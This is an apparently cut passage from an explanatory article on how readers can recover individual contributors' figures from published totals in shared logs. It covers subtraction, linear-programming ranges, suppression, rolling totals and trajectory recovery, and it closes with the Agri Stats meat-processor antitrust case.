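But a reader can add up all six totals and get 600. Each agent appears in five of them, so 600 is five times the agents' combined output, which must be 120. Subtracting each published total from 120 gives the output of the agent it leaves out, such as 24 for A and 22 for B. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton's *Secure Databases*, from the late 1970s, studies attacks in which every query covers the same number of records.

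### The test for exact recovery

Each published total is an equation in which the agents' outputs are the unknowns. The first example had two:

A + B + C + D + E + F = 120

A + B + C + D + E = 100

A reader who contributes to the log also knows its own output, which adds an equation such as B = 22. The reader can multiply these equations by any numbers and add or subtract the results. The reader can recover an agent's output if and only if some combination of the equations cancels every other agent and leaves that one. To find F, the reader subtracts the second equation from the first. To find A in the set of six totals, the reader adds all six equations, divides by five, and subtracts the equation that leaves out A.

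To see why a reader needs such a combination, suppose the operator withholds the table's last total, which leaves out F. Each of the five remaining totals covers F and four of the other agents. If A to E had each produced one unit more and F had produced four fewer, all five totals would be unchanged. A reader who knows only these totals therefore can't tell whether A produced 24 units or 25.

Any of the six agents can recover the other five agents' outputs from these totals, though F needs an extra step. E, for example, knows that it produced 16 units and that the other five agents produced 104, so the combined output is 120. Subtracting each of the other four totals from 120 gives the outputs of A, B, C and D. Subtracting those four outputs and E's own from 120 then gives F's.

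If the operator publishes only the totals of 96 and 98, A and B can each recover the other's output from the 2-unit difference. C, D, E and F cannot recover anyone's output, so whether the two totals are safe to share depends on who reads them.

How the totals overlap matters more than how many there are. Two totals were enough to expose F. If an operator published totals for a thousand groups that shared no agents and had at least two members each, a stranger would still not have enough equations to isolate any agent.

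The two caps cannot detect this disclosure because the operator applies them to each total separately. The total of 100 for A to E has the same contributors and the same largest share whether or not the operator has also published the total of 120 for A to F. On its own, the total of 100 reveals nothing exact about F, but anyone who has both totals can subtract to find that F's output is 20. No rule based only on the contributors to the total of 100 can correctly determine in both cases whether it is safe to publish.

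Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem. In a log of 100 agents with a minimum of 99, subtracting the total for 99 agents from the total for all 100 still reveals the remaining agent's contribution. A higher minimum can even make the problem worse, because it forces the totals to overlap more. Leaving the share cap aside, an operator with six agents and a minimum of three could publish separate totals for A to C and for D to F. With a minimum of five, any two totals would share at least four agents.

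If two groups with no members in common each pass the caps, their combined total passes too. Statisticians call this property subadditivity. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the same US federal guide as the primer on disclosure, explains that offices therefore don't need to test larger groups made up of safe ones. But the difference between two passing totals can still fail the caps, as with the totals of 120 and 100.

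### Ranges for outputs that stay hidden

A stranger with five of the six totals can still work out a range for each agent's output. The five totals stay the same only if the outputs of A to E all rise or fall by the same amount and F's output moves four times as far in the opposite direction. Since no output can be negative, A to E can rise by at most 5 units, when F reaches zero, and fall by at most 16, when E reaches zero. A's output is therefore between 8 and 29 units, a range too wide to be of much use.

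The share cap narrows the range of possible outputs considerably. F contributes to the total of 96, so a reader who knows that the operator enforces the cap also knows that F produced at most 24 units. That is 4 units above F's true output, so A to E can each be at most 1 unit below theirs. A contributes to the total of 98, so it produced at most 24.5 units, half a unit above its true output. B to E can't be more than half a unit above theirs either, because the possible outputs of A to E all rise or fall by the same amount.

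| Agent | True output | Range without the cap | Range with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 8 to 29 | 23 to 24.5 |
| B | 22 | 6 to 27 | 21 to 22.5 |
| C | 20 | 4 to 25 | 19 to 20.5 |
| D | 18 | 2 to 23 | 17 to 18.5 |
| E | 16 | 0 to 21 | 15 to 16.5 |
| F | 20 | 0 to 84 | 18 to 24 |

The midpoint for A is 23.75 units, an error of about 1 percent. If agents produce only whole units, only two sets of figures are possible, the true one and one in which A to E each produced one unit less and F produced 24. The operator prevented strangers from recovering the exact figures by withholding the sixth total, but anyone who knows the cap can still recover most of the information.

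With more agents and totals, a reader would use linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest and largest values of a quantity that are consistent with a set of equations and limits. The reader runs it twice for each agent, once for the minimum and once for the maximum, to get a range that statisticians call a feasibility interval. If the minimum and maximum are equal, the reader has recovered the agent's value exactly, which can happen even when the equations alone don't determine it. *Methods for Tabular Data* points out that any user can run these calculations with an ordinary software package.

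An agent with a wide interval may still be exposed, because some values in the interval may be much more likely than others. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) built an attack that infers an unknown attribute of a person from a limited, fixed set of published statistics. On a US census dataset, it strongly outperformed attacks that try to reconstruct the underlying records. They conclude that aggregation alone does not protect privacy, even when the publisher releases relatively few statistics. Their targets were people, so we can't tell from these results how accurately a similar attack would estimate a firm's output.

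### Complementary suppression

Statistical offices have long had to deal with overlapping totals because their tables usually include row and column totals. When one figure in a table fails an office's rule, hiding only that figure does little to protect it. In an example from sdcTools, an economic sector has a published total of 56,600 million euros, and two of its three subsectors have published figures of 47,600 million and 8,002 million. A reader can subtract both from the total to get the hidden third figure, 998 million.

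The office therefore has to hide a second figure that is harmless in itself, a step known as complementary or secondary suppression. If it hides the 8,002, a reader learns only that the two hidden figures add up to 9,000. But if each of the two subsectors contains a single company, each company can subtract its own figure from that total to find the other's. Similarly, the operator of the log has to withhold either the 120 or the 100 to protect F, although both pass the caps.

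A minimum of five contributors does not prevent readers from recovering hidden counts by subtraction. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, applies that minimum to a table of employees by type and working hours, hiding two counts below five. One column has a total of 19 and a visible count of 18, and the other has a total of 15 and a visible count of 12, so the hidden counts must be 1 and 3.

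Hiding more figures helps only if the office picks the right ones. Linehan and Dineen illustrate this with an invented table of 100 mining companies, split by region and type of mine. Each of the two regions has 49 coal companies and one uranium company. The office hides all three figures in the uranium column, including its total, and then the rest of the second region's row. Five of the nine figures are now missing, yet a reader can recover them all. Subtracting the first region's 49 coal companies from the coal total of 98 gives 49 for the second region, and subtracting the first region's 50 companies from the overall total of 100 gives 50. Subtracting coal companies from all companies, for each region and for the whole table, then gives the uranium figures.

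Offices normally have to hide at least two figures in every affected row and column, and even this is not always enough. The simplest pattern is a rectangle with four hidden corners. In an example from sdcTools, the hidden figures total 7 and 3 across the rows and 6 and 4 down the columns. A reader can tell that the top-left figure is at most 6, its column's total. It must also be at least 3, because the figure below it can't exceed 3, its row's total.

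The required width of the range depends on the rule that made the office hide the figure. Suppose three companies contribute 300, 20 and 10 to a total of 330, and the office allows no company more than 85 percent. The largest company has 91 percent, so the office hides the total. Since 300 would be 85 percent of about 353, sdcTools requires the office to hide enough other figures that readers cannot rule out a total of 353 or more.

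A reader who knows the required width can use it to narrow down a hidden total. In an example from *Methods for Tabular Data*, an office ensures that nobody can estimate a hidden total more closely than 20 percent, and linear programming gives a range from 80 to 120. If the total were below 100, 80 would be within less than 20 percent of it, and if it were above 100, 120 would be. The total must therefore be exactly 100.

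### Linked tables

Offices usually publish many tables from the same data. Some are hierarchical, with small industries grouped into larger ones or districts into regions, so each level totals the one below. Others are linked because they share figures or one can be calculated from another. Linehan and Dineen give the example of separate tables for debits, credits and balances. Hiding a figure in the debit table doesn't protect it if readers can calculate it from the other two.

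The office therefore has to protect linked tables together. De Wolf and Giessing, in *How to Make the τ-ARGUS Modular Method Applicable to Linked Tables*, describe a traditional procedure for two tables. The office protects the first table, hides the same figures wherever they appear in the second, and then protects the second. It hides any newly hidden figures in the first table too, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

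Protecting unsafe cells means hiding many safe ones too. In one test, two linked tables had 1,343 and 4,896 cells, and 729 of these were unsafe. The traditional procedure hid 863 safe cells to protect them. The best of the three procedures tested hid 750, which is still more than one safe cell for every unsafe one.

The pattern that loses the least information is extremely hard to compute, according to de Wolf and Giessing, so offices settle for approximations. Checking an existing pattern is much easier, and the US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for this since the mid-1970s. The software computes the range for every hidden figure, and an analyst looks for ranges that are too narrow or have an end too close to the true value. The results depend on describing the tables correctly. Linehan and Dineen warn that τ-ARGUS, a widely used program, can mistakenly classify tables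 with complicated nested hierarchies as safe.

### Logs that readers can cut on request

These methods suit an annual publication because the office knows in advance which tables it will publish. It can write down all the equations, decide what to hide and check the whole set before releasing any numbers.

A log that readers can filter by region, product or any other characteristic has no such fixed set. If readers can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, they have 59,049 possible queries. If they can pick agents individually, a log of 20 agents has more than a million groups with at least five members. A reader can recover every agent's figure from the totals for just 20 of those groups, such as the 20 that each leave out one agent.

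The operator could try to protect every total that anyone might request. De Wolf and Giessing tested a mild version of this, in which the office protects the full detailed table behind its published tables, including parts it never intends to release. This hid 805 safe cells, compared with 750 when the office protected only what it would publish. They expected this approach to hide substantially more in general. For tables that users build themselves, they concluded that consistent suppression "can hardly be achieved in full generality".

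Choosing what to hide as requests arrive is no easier, because the operator can't take back a number it has already released. An office that wants to publish the 120 can hide the 100, but an operator who gave someone the 100 yesterday can only refuse the 120 today, so what other readers see depends on who asked first. Refusing requests based on past answers is a separate protection, but the operator would have to keep track of what each reader knows. The two caps check each request separately, so a user can still combine the answers to a sequence of queries that each passed on its own, a danger that *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* identifies in online query systems.

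Two US government systems for custom data requests altered the data first so that they didn't have to rely on suppression alone. The Census Bureau's system merged detailed categories and swapped some household records before answering requests. If a table still failed the system's checks, the user received nothing and could try again with less detail. The system for a national farm survey added random noise to the weights used to calculate its statistics, and *Methods for Tabular Data* explains that this made complementary suppression unnecessary. Exact totals of unaltered log entries have neither protection.

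A log's operator can get some of the advantages of an annual publication by offering a fixed set of totals and no custom queries. Whether the equations reveal an agent's exact figure depends only on which agents each total covers, so the operator can test the set once, before publishing any figures, for exact recovery by strangers and by each contributor. It has to repeat this test whenever an agent joins, leaves or changes region. For example, if four of the five agents in the south leave, the total for all agents and the total for the north will differ by only one agent, even though both totals were in the set from the start. The operator also has to recompute the feasibility intervals every week because they depend on the outputs.

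## Following a log over time

Even if an operator publishes only one total a week, a reader can subtract one week's total from the next, because the two usually cover nearly the same agents. The caps don't prevent this either. Because outputs also change from week to week, the subtraction usually gives an estimate rather than an exact figure. The error figures for agents A to F are calculated from the invented example, not measured from a real log.

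### Entry and exit

Suppose A to E together produce 100 units one week, F joins the log the next week, and the total rises to 120. If nobody else's output changed, F produced exactly 20 units. If the output of each of the other five instead changed by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit, those changes would partly cancel, and their sum would have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 units. The reader would then know F's output to within about 2.2 units, or 11 percent.

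F is a poor test of the method, because dividing 120 by six also gives 20. The method's advantage over a simple average is clearer when E leaves. The total falls from 120 to 104, which suggests that E had been producing about 16 units, again give or take 2.2. The simple average of 20 is 4 units too high for E. All of these totals pass both caps.

If F joins or leaves four times and produces the same amount each time it takes part, the reader can average the four differences. This halves the error in the estimate to about 1.1 units, as long as the other agents' changes are unrelated from one occasion to the next.

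Insiders do better than strangers because they know how their own output changed. When the agents' outputs change independently, the advantage is small, with an error of 2.0 units for an insider and 2.2 for a stranger. The advantage grows when the agents respond to the same swings in demand. If their changes have a correlation of 0.5, a stranger's error for F rises to 3.9 units, but B can use its own change to predict the others' and keep its error to about 2.4.

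More repetitions don't help if F's arrival changes what the others do. Suppose each of the other five loses one unit of sales to F. The total then rises only to 115, and the reader puts F's output at 15 instead of 20. The same shortfall would appear every time F joined, so the reader's average would also be too low. This is a serious limitation in a market with six sellers, since a new seller probably takes much of its business from the other five.

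The survey *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes a similar attack on smart electricity meters, in which an adversary may infer one customer's readings from whether that customer is present or absent. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020), by Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, also gives subtraction as the main reason LinkedIn does not rely on minimum counts alone when it lets advertisers query statistics on what its members read.

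### Known participation

If agents often skip weeks, a reader who knows who contributed each time can use the whole history of the log at once. That knowledge might come from participant lists, like those in the Agri Stats case, or from watching which agents are active. The reader treats each week's total as a sum of the average outputs of the agents who took part:

*T*(*t*) = *a*₁(*t*)·*m*₁ + *a*₂(*t*)·*m*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*t*)·*m*ₙ + *e*(*t*)

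Here *T*(*t*) is the total in week *t*, and *a*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if agent *i* contributed that week and 0 if it didn't. The unknown *m*ᵢ is agent *i*'s average output in the weeks it contributes, and *e*(*t*) is the difference between the total in week *t* and the sum of the averages of the agents that contributed that week. Least-squares regression finds the averages that minimize the sum of the squared differences. In matrix form the solution is (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀT, where U is the attendance table, with a row for each week and a column for each agent, and T is the list of totals.

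Suppose agents A to F share a log for six weeks and a different agent is absent each week. The weekly totals are 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 and 100. A reader could recover every agent's output from these same six totals if an operator published them for a single date. Over six weeks, the reader can still recover all six outputs exactly if they never change. If each agent's output instead varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, independently from week to week, the reader's estimate of each average has an error of about 2.0 units after six weeks. The error falls to 1.0 unit after 24 weeks and 0.5 after 96.

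Researchers have closely studied this calculation as an attack on anonymous email. A mix is a relay that collects messages from many senders and forwards them in batches, so that an observer can't match senders to recipients. The observer can still count how many messages each person sends and receives in each round. *Understanding the Effects of Real-World Behavior in Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2019) analyses an attack that estimates how often each sender writes to each recipient by applying the same formula to these counts. Messages sent take the place of attendance, and messages received that of the totals.

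They tested it on about 220,000 emails from the Enron corpus, 400,000 check-ins on a location-sharing site and 180,000 mailing-list posts, which they passed through simulated mixes in rounds of roughly 60 to 100 messages. The estimates are correct on average, and their mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The error is also smaller when the target's participation varies a lot, because the observer can compare rounds where the target is very active with rounds where the target is absent. An earlier attack used this contrast directly by first estimating everyone else's behaviour from the rounds in which the target sent nothing, according to *A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (Pérez-González, Troncoso and Oya, 2019).

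The regression fails completely if every agent contributes every week, because each week then gives the same equation. It fails in part if A and B always contribute in the same weeks, because the reader can then learn only their combined average of 46 units, not how much each contributes.

The regression also gives misleading answers if the averages change. Pérez-González and colleagues show that the error tends to zero only if behaviour stays the same throughout the observed rounds. If B expands from 22 units to 30 halfway through the year, the regression gives a figure between the two that describes neither half. The reader can use a shorter period, but then has fewer weeks to average out the random changes.

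A more serious problem when agents compete is that one agent's absence may affect the others' output. If the others replace a quarter of A's 24 units whenever A is away, the total falls by only 18 units, and the reader concludes that A produces 18. Oya and colleagues found that in their data, the amount one user sent in a round was almost unrelated to the amount any other user sent, but sellers competing for the same customers are unlikely to be so independent. A supply shortage could also keep several sellers away in the same weeks, which would make their individual outputs harder to separate.

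Even a good regression gives only each agent's average, not its figure for this week. A reader who knows that A averages 24 units and B averages 22 still can't tell which of them caused a sudden fall in the total.

A reader without a participant list may be able to infer who took part. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), by Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, introduced a way to do this with counts of people by place and time. The reader trains a classifier on what they already know, then uses it to decide whether a particular person is in the published counts.

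### Rolling windows and late revisions

Operators often smooth a log by publishing a moving total, which covers the latest *k* weeks. Each new release adds the newest week and drops the oldest. If *x*(*t*) is the group's output in week *t* and *M*(*t*) is the moving total, then

*M*(*t*) − *M*(*t* − 1) = *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − *k*)

Suppose A to E have together produced 100 units a week for a long time, and each week the operator publishes a rolling 28-week total, which is 2,800. F joins, the others' output stays the same, and the next total is 2,820. The total rises by 20 because the newest week's 120 units replace the 100 from 28 weeks earlier, so the increase equals F's output in its first week.

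Requiring a minimum average age for the data would not prevent this. The weeks in the window are 0 to 27 weeks old and average 13.5 weeks, or about 94 days. An operator required to keep the average above three months could still publish the moving total every week, even though its newest data are current.

To recover the newest week's total exactly, the reader needs the total for the week that dropped out, which the operator may well publish. If weekly totals become public once they are more than three months old, the reader can look up the 100 from 28 weeks ago, add the difference of 20 and get this week's total of 120. The operator has in effect published a current weekly total that it meant to withhold for three months.

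Without the old figure, the reader has to assume that the group's output 28 weeks ago was close to its recent output. If each of the five agents' output drifts randomly by 1 unit a week, the accumulated error is about 12 units, which makes the estimate of F's 20 nearly useless. The reader can instead compare two successive differences, which cancels most of the drift and reduces the error to about 3.2 units. Recovering the newest week's output is even easier from a year-to-date total, which drops no old weeks, so subtracting last week's figure from this week's gives that output exactly.

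Statement 6 took the stricter approach and required every item to be at least three months old. A reader can still subtract one moving total from the next, but the newest week this reveals is at least three months old. Anyone assessing a data-age rule, such as the 45-day rule in the Agri Stats case, therefore has to check whether it applies to the average age of the data or to every item.

Delaying publication does not prevent recovery, and how much it protects agents depends on how quickly the figures go out of date. If an agent's output drifts randomly by about 1 unit a week, a figure from 13 weeks ago typically differs from the current one by about 3.6 units. If the output instead varies independently each week around a fixed level by about 1 unit, the typical difference is about 1.4 units, and the old figure is as good a guide as last week's. A three-month delay would also do little to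 protect prices under annual contracts, which would barely change in that time.

A revision can reveal more than a new release because the original and revised totals cover the same week, so weekly variation doesn't affect the difference between them. Suppose D reports late. On Monday the operator publishes a total of 102 for the other five agents, and on Thursday it revises the total to 120. Both totals pass both caps. Anyone who knows that D was late can subtract to find that D produced exactly 18 units. A correction to an existing entry reveals less. If A changes its entry from 24 to 21, the total falls from 120 to 117, and readers learn the size of the correction but not A's output.

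### The decision to publish

An operator who enforces the caps will publish a total in some weeks and withhold it in others, and readers who know the rules can learn something from which totals are missing.

Suppose A to E have been producing 100 units a week between them, and one week the total doesn't appear although all five contributed. The minimum of five was met, so one agent's share must have exceeded 25 percent. If B, C, D and E still produced about 76 units between them, A must have produced more than about 25.3. Rivals with an understanding to limit output would want to know about such an increase. But the missing total doesn't prove that A produced more, because it would also be missing if A stayed at 24 units and the other four fell below 72.

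An insider can remove most of the ambiguity by changing its own entry. Suppose B reports one unit less each week while the others hold steady. The operator publishes a total of 96 when B reports 18 units but publishes nothing when B reports 17, because A's 24 units are exactly a quarter of 96 and more than a quarter of 95. B can conclude that A produced more than 23.75 units and no more than 24. Subtracting its own output from a single total had shown B only that A produced at most 78. If B halves the range of possible entries each week instead of moving one unit at a time, it needs about five weeks. B must either misreport its output or really cut it, and the method fails if A's output changes in the meantime.

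The minimum-contributor rule can also reveal attendance. If a total based on five agents disappears for one week and then returns, one of the five was probably absent. A reader who identifies the absent agent can add that week to the attendance table for the regression.

A similar leak remains even in a system that publishes no totals. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (Boyd, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) presents a service for people who worry that they have revealed too much about themselves online. A user enters details such as age, location and employer and learns only whether fewer than a set number of people in a database match those details. Two servers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and neither learns the query or the count. Boyd and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls one server and any number of users learns essentially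 nothing beyond the permitted outputs, as long as the two servers don't collude.

But a user can learn more by comparing those outputs than from either one alone. If the database changes between two identical queries, the user can learn whether the change moved the count across the threshold. Boyd and colleagues consider this unavoidable for any system that gives exact, repeatable answers about changing data. They also don't let users choose the threshold, because a user could find the count by trying one threshold after another, much as B finds A's output by varying its own entry. They mention random noise and limits on repeated queries as possible remedies but don't include them in their design.

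Diffix, a database system that refuses questions about very small groups, uses a random threshold because earlier research had shown that a fixed one was a privacy risk (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018, *When the Signal is in the Noise*). It draws a threshold of around four for each group of people and reuses it whenever the same group comes up, so one more member does not reliably turn a refusal into an answer. Gadotti and colleagues add that refusing with a zero reveals less than refusing with an error message, because Diffix adds noise to its answers and a zero could be a real answer. A log of exact totals can't hide refusals this way, because readers would not believe a total of zero for five active agents.

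### Paths recovered from location counts

If contributors behave regularly enough, readers of a log may be able to recover individuals' actions without an arrival, an absence or a gap. In the best-known demonstration, *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reduced the movements of phone users in a large Chinese city to counts of how many were near each base station in each half-hour. They then tried to reconstruct each person's path from the counts alone. They used two datasets, one covering 100,000 users of a mobile network for a week and the other about 15,500 users of a phone app for two weeks.

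The method links the people counted in one half-hour to those counted in the next. If a base station has three users, it has three unnamed entries, and the attacker has to decide which entry in the next half-hour belongs to the same person. An algorithm chooses the set of links with the lowest total cost, and the cost depends on the time of day:

- At night, it assumes that people stay where they are. In the network data, 62 percent of users connected to only one base station between midnight and 6 a.m., and in the app data 88 percent did.
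- During the day, it assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed.
- From one day to the next, it joins the daily paths whose most visited places are most alike, because people repeat their routines and differ from one another.

Xu and colleagues report that they correctly recovered 91 percent of the points on users' paths in the app data and 73 percent in the network data. The recovered paths had no names attached, but in more than 95 percent of cases the two most visited places distinguished a path from all the others. The 73 percent is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, where accuracy on the network data fell from 99 percent with 1,000 users to about 50 percent with 100,000.

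The app result is weak evidence about a minimum of five contributors. The city had more than 8,000 base stations for 15,500 users, an average of fewer than two users per station, so an operator with that minimum would have withheld most of the counts. In a more relevant test, Xu and colleagues combined the network data into districts of about 100 base stations. Each district averaged more than a thousand users, far above any minimum in use, yet accuracy rose from 73 to 89 percent. The rise is probably due in part to an easier task, since many people spend most of the day in one district. The share of paths that could be singled out from two places also fell, from 95 to 62 percent. Longer time slots didn't protect users either, as accuracy rose to 82 percent when the slots grew from 30 minutes to three hours.

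Other researchers could not check these results because the data were private and the paper left out implementation details. *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the attack and ran it on two public datasets. The original method recovered at most 41 percent of the points for a few dozen people in Beijing. An improved version, which also learned common routes and compared each day with several earlier ones, reached 54 percent. The best result for taxis in Porto was 32 percent.

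D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the leak is real but that 91 percent probably overstates what an attacker could do in practice. The attack needs a complete record of the same people at regular intervals, and those people must barely move at night. Their own test was also imperfect, because it had far fewer users and they had to fill long gaps by assuming that people stayed at their last known location. Still, Xu and colleagues had found the attack easier with fewer users, so the small number of users doesn't readily explain the lower accuracy.

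*Learning to Attack* (2025) considers a publisher who releases a region containing a person's location instead of the exact spot. The publisher makes each region large enough that no cell within it has more than a set probability of being the right one. That guarantee covers a single moment, and the paper also studies attacks over time. For example, if two successive regions have ten cells each but share only two, someone who hasn't moved must be in one of those two, and the probability for each rises from 10 to 50 percent.

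### Regularities in software agents

Xu and colleagues expect the same weakness in any statistics about individuals whose records are regular over time and differ from one another. They suggest card payments, app use and web browsing as examples but didn't test them. Software agents' records would probably be regular enough but may not differ enough.

The matching method links separate entries, so it works on a log that shows how many agents chose each supplier, or one that lists prices in order without names. It doesn't work on a log that gives only a total, such as 100 units. Suppose the five prices one week are 9.80, 9.90, 10.00, 10.10 and 10.20 dollars, and the next week they are 9.60, 9.80, 9.90, 10.00 and 10.10. If agents rarely change their prices, the agent charging 10.20 most likely cut its price to 9.60. The reader has then followed one agent through a price cut without yet knowing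 which agent it was.

Many agents would have an equivalent of staying put at night, since an agent that changes its price only when a rule triggers it will usually charge the same as last week. Agents that run on a schedule may also repeat their weekly patterns more exactly than people do, unless their models respond differently to the same inputs. The assumption of steady movement fits agents less well. A factory's output changes gradually because capacity limits it, but an agent can change its price by any amount at once. The poor results for taxis show how much worse the method performs when its assumptions don't fit, although D'Silva and colleagues expect assumptions designed for other kinds of movement to do better.

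The last requirement, that contributors differ from one another, is the most doubtful. Agents that share a model and its default settings may be too alike for a reader to tell whose entry is whose, but in that case the plain average reveals what each of them did.

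## Outside data: how meat processors named the entries in anonymized reports

A reader who has followed an unnamed entry from week to week still needs information from outside the log to work out whose it is. This step is called linkage. The fullest account of companies doing it comes from a US lawsuit against Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985 that compiles benchmarking reports for meat processors.

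The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined within two months. The case settled in 2026, before any trial. The complaint, which the Federal Register (2026) printed with the proposed judgment, is the plaintiffs' account, and they chose the evidence in it. Some of its claims are bare allegations, others quote processors' emails and presentations, and a few rest on sworn testimony. Agri Stats accepted the judgment without admitting anything, and the judgment contains no findings of fact.

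In its answer to the complaint, Agri Stats (2024) denied knowing that processors could identify one another in its reports and denied ignoring warnings about this. It said it lacked the knowledge to respond to the allegations about what the processors themselves did. It admitted that it often listed the subscribing facilities at the front of its reports.

The company also denied the paragraph alleging that many reports gave separate data for each facility. This probably reflects the habit of denying whole paragraphs, because the judgment it later accepted lets some existing reports keep sharing anonymized data from individual contributors. There is little doubt that such entries existed, but it is less certain how often processors identified the contributors behind them, and how accurately.

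### What the reports contained

Agri Stats took data directly from the processors' accounting systems, audited it and converted it to common categories. It then returned the results in "books" hundreds of pages long. A processor could receive them only if it contributed complete data for all its facilities.

| Content | Example from the complaint | Contributors behind each figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rows for single facilities | Breeder chicks placed at each plant, with a line number in place of a name | One |
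| Rankings | Processors in order of profit margin, or one processor's price rank for a product | One for each position |
| Averages and totals | National average price of one kind of packaged drumstick | Several, but sometimes only two |
| Participant lists | The company and location of every plant in a report | Named openly |

Rivals would want names for the breeder chick rows because placements can signal a plan to expand. These birds lay the eggs that become meat chickens, starting about six months after a company places them on a farm, so a processor that plans to expand has to place more of them that far ahead. A February 2013 book covered plants that handled birds heavier than 7.5 pounds. It listed the plants by company and location, then gave each plant's chick placements on a numbered line, next to the previous year's figure.

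Processors cared who was on the lists. According to the complaint, the pork company Seaboard left the reports for a time in 2017, and a finance executive at its rival Smithfield asked Agri Stats when it would return. An employee replied that Seaboard would not be in the January report. Smithfield then knew that the January report's totals would exclude Seaboard. A reader needs to know when a rival is missing to estimate its figure by comparing totals with and without it. The complaint doesn't claim that Smithfield made this calculation.

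### From one recognizable plant to the rest of its data

According to the complaint, an employee first recognizes one plant by an unusual feature of its operations or products that people in the industry would know, then looks for that plant's numbers elsewhere in the books.

The second step worked because the same figures appeared in several places and were very precise. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that once he had identified a facility on the operations profit page, he could find its data in the other books. He said Agri Stats often printed figures to four decimal places, so he could recognize a number when it came up again.

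The same thing can happen in the worked example if the operator publishes unnamed rows as well as totals. Suppose one table lists each agent's cost per unit and the share of its output it sells frozen, and another lists cost per unit and output. The operator shuffles the rows in both. Everyone in the market knows that D is the only agent selling frozen goods, and the one row with frozen sales has a cost of 7.3182 dollars. The row with that cost in the other table lists an output of 18 units, so D produced 18 units.

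Printing costs to more decimals makes accidental matches rarer. Suppose six agents' costs are spread evenly between 7 and 8 dollars. With four decimals, the chance that any of the other five has the same printed cost as D is about 0.05 percent. With one decimal, it is 41 percent. Precision matters more in a large table. Among 100 plants, a given plant has about a 1 percent chance of sharing its figure with another at four decimals, but a 63 percent chance at two.

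A participant list helps the reader name the remaining rows. Six names can be matched to six rows in 720 ways, but only 120 are left once the reader has named one row, and only 6 after three. Without the list, the reader can't be sure that a given rival is in the table and can't name the last row by elimination.

The complaint alleges that many companies did this regularly:

- Tyson held regular meetings about its competitors' pork prices, using rows it had identified in a procedure it called the "naming process". Employees from several departments took part.
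- An employee of the chicken company Mountaire considered identifying the rows part of her official duties.
- Cargill kept a spreadsheet in December 2015 that tracked the turkey prices of four named competitors, based on an Agri Stats report on retail and deli products.
- An employee of the turkey company Butterball claimed to be able to pick out the companies in a profit ranking "with 100% certainty".

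The Butterball claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is a boast that the plaintiffs quoted, and whoever made it could have been certain of the names without having checked them. An employee could confirm the company's own place in the ranking but usually couldn't check the others. The Tyson testimony is stronger because the witness was under oath and described a method that would clearly work.

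The case shows that removing only a company's name gives it little protection, but it does not show that the two caps fail. A row for one plant has a single contributor who supplies 100 percent of it, so an operator who applied either cap would have withheld every such row. Most of what the complaint calls deanonymizing was linking unnamed rows to companies, which did not require processors to break a total into its parts.

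### What the averages gave away

Other parts of the reports were true aggregates, and the caps are relevant to these. Agri Stats's sales reports compared each processor's price for a product with the industry average. The complaint reproduces a line for marinated drumsticks, chilled and packed in jumbo trays. The line showed the processor's own sales and the industry's, so the processor could work out that it had about 19 percent of the market. It also showed the processor's price, the average price and the top-quartile average, and ranked the processor's price seventh of eight, or second lowest.

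That is enough to remove one's own price from the average. If *w* is the reader's share of sales, *p* its own price and *P* the average weighted by volume, the others' average price is

(*P* − *w* · *p*)/(1 − *w*)

Suppose the reader charges 1.90 dollars, the industry average is 2.00 and the reader's share is 19 percent. Its rivals then charge 2.02 on average. That average gives a rival's exact price if the reader has one rival, but not if it has seven.

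Agri Stats sometimes reported product categories with as few as two processors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the settlement. Each of the two could have subtracted its own figures from a single line of the report to find its rival's, though the complaint doesn't describe anyone doing this.

The top-quartile price could have exposed one company in a slightly larger group. If the quartile was a quarter of the sellers, the top quartile for a product with four sellers contained only one seller, and its "average" was the highest price any of them charged.

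Much of the conduct in the complaint, however, did not require recovering individual figures. In January 2010, Tyson began a plan to raise its fresh chicken prices to the national average in Agri Stats's weekly report. It started 3.8 cents per pound below the average and tracked the gap every week. By May 2012, it had raised its average price for these products by more than 20 percent. Tyson needed to know only that competitors in general charged more, not which competitor charged what. Its sales staff did not expect competitors to respond by cutting prices.

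In another example, a weekly report gave the total weight of various chicken cuts in processors' freezers. Shortly after a March 2011 edition showed six weeks of falling stocks, Mountaire's chief executive wrote that the sales staff should raise prices.

These examples show that preventing identification would not stop every anticompetitive use of shared data. If the complaint is right, companies used averages of many competitors' prices to raise their own, and averages that met both caps would have worked just as well. The U.S. Department of Justice likewise says that even averages and anonymized figures may reduce competition by helping firms observe their market. The caps protect the secrecy of each contributor's figure, which is only part of what antitrust law is concerned with.

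### How much prices moved

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, estimated the reports' effect on prices. His results were never tested at trial and are known mainly from the plaintiffs' summary.

He first looked at how chicken processors reacted to the sales reports. In a competitive market, he reasoned, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low prices rise. He tracked the prices of the ten products at the top and the ten at the bottom of each report's list of lost or gained revenue over one and two months. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the report showed as low as to cut one it showed as high. General inflation would also produce more increases than decreases, so the result depends partly on how well his regression allowed for it.

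For the other estimates, he used the dates when reporting began or ended. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in 2019 in response to private lawsuits, and had earlier started and ended a bacon program.

| Product | Event | Estimated change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | Reporting stopped | Down by up to 14.7% |
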